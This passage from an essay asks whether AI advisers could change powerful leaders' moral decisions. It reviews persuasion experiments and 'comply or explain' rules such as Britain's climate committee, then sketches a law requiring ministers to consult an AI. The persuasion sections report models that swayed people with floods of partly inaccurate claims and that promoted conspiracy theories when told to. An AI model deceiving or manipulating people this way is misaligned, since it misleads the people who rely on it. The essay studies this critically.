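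*Science*, which published the study, has since issued an expression of concern. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers screened participants inconsistently and that a coding error added stray rows to the public data. The researchers, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), say the corrected results match the originals in direction, significance and size. They reposted the data in September 2026 with the same 20% figure. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

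So the effect is probably real but partial. According to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, most participants still believed the theory afterwards.

Persuasion may be harder in moral disagreements, because an adviser can run out of facts. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. Within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in 2025, they recruited a total of 1,514 Americans who held conspiratorial views about the event. Talking with an AI lowered belief by about 7 points out of 100, compared with a chat about something else. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging caution and asking questions.

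The later effects were mixed. Two months after the Trump conversations, participants who had talked to the debunking AI were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. About a month after the Kirk conversations, beliefs about an attack on a church did not detectably differ, although general belief in conspiracies was about 3 points lower.

### AI against champion debaters

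Optimists can also point to experiments that compared AI directly with skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four, with 6,923 participants in total. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI.

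The human persuaders included 87 members of the public who had done best in a tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for coaching and practised against the AI that had beaten them. The table shows how much each kind of persuader moved people, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

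| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 13.9 |

Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. But most of the persuasion had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

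### Why the AI was persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found little support for the optimist's expectation that an AI will succeed because it understands its listener. Their experiments covered 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Giving a model details about the listener, such as the person's opinion and the reasons for it, increased persuasion by 0.4 points on average, and no version of this increased it by as much as 1. Models told to use moral reframing, which means putting an argument in terms of values the listener already holds, did worse than models simply told to be as persuasive as possible.

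Telling the model to supply facts and evidence helped most, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. It also made the most persuasive models less accurate. Under that instruction, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combination of methods, which the researchers estimated would move people 15.9 points, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

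The contest with the debaters supports the same conclusion. The unlimited AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed-down AI made about 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were barely more likely to suspect lying when more of the claims were false.

Despite these results, knowing the listener might still matter when the listener is a leader. The models in the 2025 experiments had a few facts about a stranger, whereas the housing minister's adviser has worked with her for two years. It might know which of her constituents she still thinks about, and that could help it persuade her far more than knowing her age and party would. But the evidence so far suggests that AI persuades by producing more claims than anyone can check, which is a poor way to correct someone's moral judgment.

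### From opinions to conduct

In the fourth experiment against human persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. They talked with either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by just under 7 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but the difference was less than 15 pence, and people were giving from money they had only just received. When participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on their donations.

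Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking to a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Of the eight instructions compared, the one to give facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting people to sign.

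Opinions also changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who already did. If this holds for leaders, a very persuasive adviser could change a reluctant leader's mind without getting them to act. It might have more effect on someone like Moskovitz, who already agreed that digital minds matter but had declined to act.

Philosophers have tested more directly whether moral argument changes conduct. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) reviewed two studies of honesty and two of student donations to charity. He found no overall effect of teaching ethics, but thought there was too little research to draw a conclusion.

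*Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) describes a later controlled study of 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. Some read an article on the ethics of eating meat, and the rest read one on charitable giving. Each group met for a 50-minute discussion and could watch a related video. Without the students' knowledge, the researchers then examined their meal card purchases. According to Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*, meat fell from 52% to 45% of spending in the group that had studied it, with no sign of a rebound over the two months of data. The same researchers extended the work to 730 more students in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*.

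This is good evidence that moral argument can change what people do, and the change lasted longer than most sceptics would have predicted. But the discussion with classmates may have mattered as much as the argument. Schwitzgebel also told Scientific American that the team chose meat partly because students' attitudes to it are variable and unstable. A student with no fixed view gives up very little by switching to a bean burrito.

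### When the listener is powerful

Participants in the AI experiments were paid and had to stay for at least two exchanges, whereas a president could stop after one. The experiments therefore can't show how many powerful people would spend 14 minutes with an adviser that was trying to change their minds, and those who most need correction may be the first to leave.

A leader's staff can also reduce the adviser's influence. Even a chief of staff with no wish to suppress anything might have a second AI condense the adviser's case into one page, which would weaken it. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message with one model and 52% more with another, so the message kept about two-thirds of the effect. A chief of staff who wanted to undermine the adviser could have the second AI rebut every argument. If the second AI is willing to mislead, it may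 be just as persuasive as the first, and the leader could return to her original view.

A ruler would also lose more by agreeing than participants in the donation experiment, who could give away at most £1. If he agreed to return a province, he might lose his office as well. The effects in these experiments would very likely shrink as people stood to lose more by agreeing, although nobody has measured how fast.

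Leaders also have reason to suspect manipulation, especially if their own governments use persuasive AI on voters. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues note in the 2026 contest paper that labels on AI-written messages have not been found to make them less persuasive, so knowing that an AI is speaking may not protect anyone.

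A careful leader might decide in advance not to let an AI adviser change her mind. If she knows it could convince her of almost anything, being convinced is weak evidence that the adviser is right, and the evidence gets weaker as the adviser gets more persuasive. Refusing to listen would then be reasonable for a leader who wants the truth, though leaders who want to avoid it would also find the policy convenient. To answer her objection, the adviser would have to show that it persuades people of true things more easily than false ones.

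### Persuasion that works whether or not the claim is true

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in experiments on conspiracy beliefs. The 3,996 participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued either for it or against it. Nearly all the theories were false. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued in favor. Participants rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and its arguments as stronger.

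Suppose a ruler hears equal numbers of true and false claims from such an adviser, and that these averages describe him. About 47% of the total movement in his beliefs (12.1 out of 25.7) would be towards the truth, which is no better than chance. He would have changed his mind without becoming more likely to be right, and it would be odd to call that moral correction, even when he ended up with the right view. Correction requires giving reasons that affect the result. In the experiments on AI advice about moral dilemmas, the reasons given often made no difference.

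The 4,000 tenants keep their homes whether the minister is convinced by the argument or gives in to a flood of claims, so someone who cares only about the outcome could object that the difference doesn't matter. But an adviser that can persuade people whether or not its claims are true would serve whoever instructs it, and the outcome would then depend on that person's values. If the minister's critics used such an adviser to get round her, somebody would need to correct the critics.

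Persuasion favours the truth more when the AI has to be honest. In the third experiment, the AI was told to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against a theory still lowered belief by 11.0 points, so honesty hardly weakened the adviser when it was arguing for the truth. But arguing for a theory now raised belief by only 4.6 points. By the same rough calculation, about 71% of the movement would be towards the truth. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the AI didn't really try, and often ended up arguing against it. Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that telling a model to use fabricated information made it no more persuasive.

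A developer can build this restraint into a model. In the fourth experiment, three of four leading models promoted the theories when told to. The other, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against them, and belief in them fell by 14 points.

Accurate statements can still mislead, which probably explains the remaining 4.6 points. For example, the minister's adviser could tell her ten true stories about evicted tenants and none about the families who would live in the new flats. So an honest moral adviser would also have to give her the best case for the other side, and no experiment has measured how persuasive an adviser would be if it did.

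Truth's advantage may also depend on the subject. A fact-checker can find out whether a landlord offered the tenants new homes, but can't rate the claim that the tenants' interests count as much as the owners'. The conspiracy experiments show that honesty favours the truth about facts. No one knows whether it also favours the truth about values, and it's hard to see how anyone could test that without first agreeing on some moral answers.

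Honesty probably has a practical advantage too. After each conversation that promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and another AI conversation corrected its false claims. Belief in the theory fell to about 6 points below where it had started. In the fourth experiment, the researchers also allowed the AI to invent evidence when it argued against a theory, and later corrections left its effect in place. So people may keep a true belief after learning that some of the evidence for it was false. A ruler who discovered that his adviser had tricked him into a good decision might likewise stand by the decision, but he'd be unlikely to listen to that adviser again.

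### One hearing

An optimist can accept all this and still reply that hearing an argument once may be enough, because some decisions are hard to undo. Examples include signing a treaty that divides up resources in space or writing the values of an automated army into law. If a leader signs soon after hearing a good argument, it hardly matters that the argument's effect would have faded within months. Louis XV was able to call back his mistress, but a ruler who had signed away a power might not be able to recover it.

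But the same applies to bad arguments. If the effect of a conversation is strongest in the first few hours, the last adviser to see the leader before she signs has a large advantage, and her staff decide who that is.

To change the mind of the prime minister who was 90% sure about closing the border, a single hearing would also have to lower her confidence by at least 40 points. In the first of the conspiracy experiments, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory moved that far, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. This is perhaps the most encouraging result for the optimist, because it suggests that truth has an advantage when people change their minds by a lot. But these participants had chosen theories they were unsure about, and a prime minister with a public position is in a very different state of mind.

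A leader who uses an adviser every day will have many conversations with it. Suppose each monthly conversation moves her 10 points and she keeps 40% of any shift until the next month. After the second conversation she would have moved 14 points, and eventually her total shift would be about 7 points before each conversation and 17 after it. Repetition would help, but at these rates it would never produce a 40-point change. Real people might get bored, or they might repeat the arguments to others and so convince themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the questions still to test.

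To show that one conversation can win over a reluctant listener, researchers would need people with real authority who had already taken a public position. Shortly before a vote, they could offer a random half of these people one conversation with an honest AI, and tell them that it would argue against their position. They would then count how everyone voted, including those who refused the offer or left after a minute. Opponents and staff should be free to respond to the AI's arguments before the vote, as they would be in real life.

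Such a study would have to be large. Suppose one in five people offered the conversation accepts, and it changes the votes of one in ten of those who do, so the effect among everyone offered it is 2 percentage points. If 5% would have changed their vote anyway, the researchers would need about 2,200 people in each half of the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. There are only about two hundred heads of government, so the participants would have to be people like local councillors, who have much less to lose by changing their minds.

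## Would rules that force leaders to consult and respond change what they do?

The councillors in that imagined experiment could refuse the conversation or leave after a minute, but a law could take away both options. On the institutional view, a leader's willingness to hear moral advice matters much less if she has to ask for it, publish it and reply to it. She may resent the procedure and learn nothing from it, but her opponents can quote the advice, and she has to defend in public a refusal to follow it that she could otherwise have kept private.

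A rule can make a leader consult an adviser, and it can protect the adviser's freedom to disagree. It can't persuade her that the advice is right, but it can sometimes get her to follow it anyway by making refusal worse for her than compliance.

### From asking to needing permission

The duties in this table run from lightest to heaviest, and each usually includes the ones above it.

| Duty | What the leader must do | Easiest way round it |
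|---|---|---|
| Consult | Ask for the advice and consider it before deciding | Ask after making up her mind |
| Publish | Let others read the advice | Declare it secret, or bury it in a huge document |
| Respond | Answer in public by a deadline | Reply without addressing the objection |
| Comply or explain | Follow the advice or say why not | Give reasons that would fit any case |
| Obtain consent | Wait for the adviser's approval | Appoint an adviser who will approve |

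American environmental law shows how little a duty to consult demands. Since 1970, federal agencies have had to study and publish the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a ski resort, the Supreme Court held that the law forbids uninformed decisions but not unwise ones, so an agency may approve a harmful project once it has properly described the harm. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court told judges to defer to agencies on how much to study. It accepted an agency's approval of a Utah railway even though the agency had not looked closely at the extra oil drilling and refining the railway might bring about.

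Under the same kind of duty, the housing minister could evict her 4,000 tenants as long as she first read what eviction would do to them. The law probably affects decisions mainly through publication, because people who object learn of the harm early enough to campaign or sue.

A duty to respond requires a little more of leaders. Under Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, a committee can report on whether ministers have properly considered how a policy might harm animals, and the minister must respond in Parliament within three months. This is a rare law that makes leaders answer for how they treat beings that can't vote or otherwise punish them. But ministers appoint the committee's members, and they can leave a policy unchanged after considering its effects on animals.

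Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has agreed to follow the rulings of its Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts, on individual posts, but it need only reply in public to the board's recommendations on policy. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech without referring the changes to the board. Three months later the board criticised the company for acting hastily.

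Giving the adviser a veto is risky because an empty post then blocks any decision that needs the adviser's approval. American researchers on in vitro fertilisation could not get funding because nobody appointed the ethics board that had to approve their grants. An adviser with a veto can also be wrong. Ambrose used something very like a veto to protect the mob that burned a synagogue. A comply-or-explain rule lets a leader overrule a mistaken adviser, provided she says why.

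### Thirty years of explanations

Britain has applied "comply or explain" to company boards since 1992, when a committee led by Sir Adrian Cadbury wrote a code for them. A listed company can ignore one of the code's provisions, such as having different people as chair and chief executive, if it tells shareholders why. Shareholders are then supposed to judge the reason.

*Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2005), an early version of their 2010 article, used annual reports to track whether 245 large non-financial companies complied with eight provisions of the code from the end of 1998 to the middle of 2004. Compliance rose from about 77% to 91%, with the largest gains on provisions that were new or stricter in the 1998 version of the code. For example, the share of companies that limited directors' service contracts to a year rose from 35% to 80%. This suggests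 that the code changed what companies did, although the collapse of Enron also made investors more interested in governance during those years, and the study had no comparison group of companies outside the code.

Companies complied with the code in roughly ninety of every hundred cases, but those that didn't usually explained themselves poorly. Two gave no reason, six gave a reason that would have fitted any company, and two pointed to something specific about their situation. Reuters explained in 1999 that it had not named a senior independent director because it thought the appointment "unnecessary at present". The BBA group gave a better explanation. It had appointed three new outside directors within the year and wanted to let the board settle before choosing one of them for the role.

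Shareholders hardly seemed to notice the difference. Arcot and colleagues found that companies usually repeated the same explanation year after year until they switched to full compliance. The supermarket chain Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions, and shareholders apparently left it alone while profits were good. In 2004, after taking over a rival, it issued its first profit warning, and its first outside director arrived the following March. If shareholders ignore bad reasons until they start losing money, voters may well ignore bad reasons for harming foreigners or animals.

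The regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), still finds similar faults. The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) describes several companies that claimed full compliance although they had clearly departed from a provision. One company's chair should have been independent on appointment but wasn't, and the company defended this by reporting that the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively". When it published this guidance, the FRC (2026) partly blamed investors and their advisers for treating any departure with suspicion, which leads companies to declare full compliance even where another arrangement would serve shareholders better.

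The FRC (2025) thought that companies departing from the code were increasingly giving clear reasons. A year later, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate Reporting* (2026), 39 of the 100 companies the FRC reviewed reported a departure, up from 25, and the FRC said the explanations could be better. The rise could mean that more companies are ignoring the code or that more are admitting it.

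So the code moved companies towards visible compliance and did little to make them give good reasons. A simple model shows why a leader might behave similarly. Suppose each change an adviser recommends would lose her between 0 and 10 points of support, with the losses spread evenly across that range, and each refusal would lose her 2 points because critics would find fault with her reasons. She will accept the 20% of recommendations that would lose her less than 2 points. If hardly anyone reads her reasons, and refusing loses her only 0.2 points, she will accept 2% of them. In both cases she accepts the recommendations that lose her the least support. The high compliance of British companies may partly reflect how little they lost by following most provisions.

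### The climate committee

Britain's Climate Change Committee, a small body of independent experts, is a better guide to how governments behave. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, a minister must set a limit on national emissions, called a carbon budget, for every five-year period. The minister must take the committee's advice into account, publish reasons if the budget differs from the level it recommended, and keep emissions within the budget.

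Ministers have mostly set carbon budgets at the levels the committee advised. The first three budgets, set in 2009, followed its advice, according to NS Energy. Parliament asked for an extra review of the fourth before adopting the committee's advice, according to the London School of Economics. But in 2016 Parliament ignored advice to count emissions from international shipping. The government set the sixth budget at the advised level (*Carbon budgets* (2016), a government page) and did the same with the seventh. The energy secretary, Ed Miliband, announced a seventh budget of 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide or its equivalent, according to *Tuesday 2nd June 2026* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

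Accepting these numbers was fairly easy for Miliband because the Act makes ministers set each budget about twelve years ahead, so he was committing whoever governs from 2038 to 2042. How governments act on nearer targets is better evidence of whether they will make sacrifices.

The UK's record on its emissions targets is mixed. It met its first three carbon budgets and is on track for the fourth, according to the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026). It beat the third even though the committee had warned in 2013 that it was not on track. A minister quoted in Hansard's *Friday 24th May 2024* (2024) credited the government's policies, though the pandemic also cut emissions in that period. But the government has also promised to cut emissions by at least 68% from 1990 levels by 2030, and the committee found credible plans for only 44% of the reductions this still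 requires. Another 15% had plans with some risks, and 17% had no plan.

This gap makes it risky to measure an adviser's influence by what leaders say. *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies* (Dudley, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) studied the government's responses to the committee's recommendations from 2009 to 2020 and used written acceptance as a proxy for influence, so a promise counted as a success even if the government never acted on it. The responses may still show what makes a government accept advice. *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations* (2025), a briefing from the British climate research centre CAST, reports that repeating a rejected recommendation made acceptance more likely, and that governments were more likely to reject advice addressed to a department without the relevant powers. An AI adviser could easily repeat its advice every year,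 which might help offset how quickly the effect of a single conversation fades.

The courts have also enforced the Act, though they can't make the government's plans ambitious. In 2022 and again in 2024, the High Court found the government's plans for meeting its carbon budgets unlawful, and ministers had to write new ones. The latest plan, from October 2025, projects slower cuts from transport and buildings than the one it replaced, partly because the switch to new technologies had been slow.

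Wales has a similar rule to protect the interests of people not yet born. Under a 2015 law, public bodies must take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendations of a future generations commissioner unless they have a good reason not to, and they must publish their response. In 2019 the Welsh first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled a motorway near Newport that the commissioner had opposed and a planning inspector had supported. He cited its cost and environmental damage, so it is unclear how much the commissioner influenced his decision.

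### A duty to consult an AI

Suppose a law required the housing minister to consult an AI moral adviser, publish its answer and reply in parliament before introducing any bill that would make more than a thousand people leave their homes.

If she could pick the model, she could try several until one gave the answer she wanted, as a king could with theologians. With twelve suitable models, each with an independent 20% chance of overlooking the wrong done to the tenants, she would have about a 93% chance of finding at least one that overlooked it. If an independent office instead drew three of the twelve by lot, the chance that all three would overlook it would be less than 1%, though it would be higher if the models shared the same mistakes.

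A government could still capture the office by appointing friendly members, or disable it by appointing nobody. The law could reduce the second risk by letting the opposition choose the models whenever the office has no members. A government could also press the companies to change the models, as the US government has tried to do through its purchasing rules. That would be harder to prevent, but drawing only from models the public already uses would make such pressure harder to hide.

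The wording of the question matters as much as the choice of model, as President Lee and his opponents showed with Gemini. The law could therefore set the questions in advance, such as who would lose by the bill, whether they had agreed to it, and what the best moral objection is. The leader would still control the documents the model reads, so the tenants' representatives should be able to add their own. If she has already promised the bill in a speech, as leaders often had before they asked an ethics council, the answer comes too late to do much good.

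Publication could work better for an AI adviser than for a human committee. If the government has to release the exact question, the documents, the instructions and the version of the model, a journalist can put the same question to the same model, change one fact and see whether the answer changes. This kind of test isn't possible with a human committee such as Warnock's. The developer would have to keep old versions available, and the law would need a narrow exemption for secrets, because a government could easily call anything embarrassing a matter of national security.

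The minister could also test drafts of the bill in private, revising it until the model's responses contained no objections. The consultation law would have worked if she did this by compensating the tenants, but not if she only described the evictions as "temporary relocation" to avoid an objection.

The minister's reply is probably the weakest part of the design. Arcot and colleagues counted an explanation as good if it gave specific, verifiable circumstances, and few companies bothered to write one. An AI could write any minister a specific, courteous reply in seconds, so a well-written explanation would no longer be evidence that anyone had thought about the objection. The law could instead require commitments that people can check later. The FRC already advises companies that depart from the code to say when they expect to comply. Similarly, the minister might promise every tenant a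 new flat within two years, and anyone could then count how many tenants had one.

Finally, someone has to be able to enforce the duty to consult and respond. The tenants could sue if the leader skipped a step, but judges would probably check only that she had asked, published and replied, much as American judges do with environmental reviews. People not yet born can't sue, and neither can digital minds, so someone like Wales's Future Generations Commissioner would need the right to sue for them. A government could weaken enforcement by narrowing who may go to court. Opponents could also abuse the right to sue by using it to delay bills that wrong nobody.

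### Repeal and ritual

The most obvious objection to such rules is that they bind only leaders who can't repeal them. A dictator could abolish the duty as soon as it became inconvenient, and an elected government could do so more slowly. AJ Bell's *Government commits to 87% cut in UK's climate emissions by 2040* reports that the Conservatives and Reform UK both promise to scrap Britain's net zero policies. According to the Climate Change Committee's *CCC Mitigation Monitoring Framework*, Scotland replaced its annual emissions targets with five-year budgets in 2024, but then set those budgets in line with the committee's advice.

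A government can weaken an adviser without changing the law. IEMA's *UK government warned of legal action for ignoring climate watchdog* reported that the Climate Change Committee's annual budget fell by 14.7% between 2014–15 and 2016–17, and that it had to rent smaller offices. In *The role of independent bodies in climate governance*, Averchenkova (2018) wrote that ministers had also been slow to approve new members.

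The objection is strongest against the most powerful actors. This is a serious problem because their decisions matter most. It is weaker against the head of an AI company, who can't repeal a national law, though he may be able to lobby against it. Its strength also depends on when the rule is adopted. The Climate Change Act has lasted since 2008 under governments of both main parties, and a party that wants to repeal it has to defend that to voters. A duty to consult an AI adviser would have the same protection only if a country adopted it while elections and courts still worked. Politicians might accept it then, because none of them would know who would later hold power and each would want a check on the others.

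If AI systems did most of the government's administrative work, a country could also build the rule into them, so that they refused to carry out the evictions until the minister's reply was public. She couldn't get around this by ignoring a court. But anyone with the access to change those systems could remove the rule, and after a seizure of power, the person the rule was meant to restrain would have that access.

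Forced consultation may also become a ritual, as British companies' explanations largely did. Even so, the code got many companies to appoint outside directors and shorten contracts. Those changes are easy to see, but it is hard to tell whether a minister has thought seriously about her tenants. A duty would probably do more good if it required visible acts, such as meeting some of the people who would lose their homes, or returning to parliament on a fixed date to report what had happened to them.

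Such rules can also discourage a leader who would have listened anyway. Once her questions become public documents, lawyers will vet them, and she may come to see the adviser as a weapon for her opponents. A minister who might have asked an AI in private whether she was being fair to the tenants would then have good reason not to. The law could avoid this by covering only formal consultations, but then it would not require her to bring up the tenants in her private conversations.
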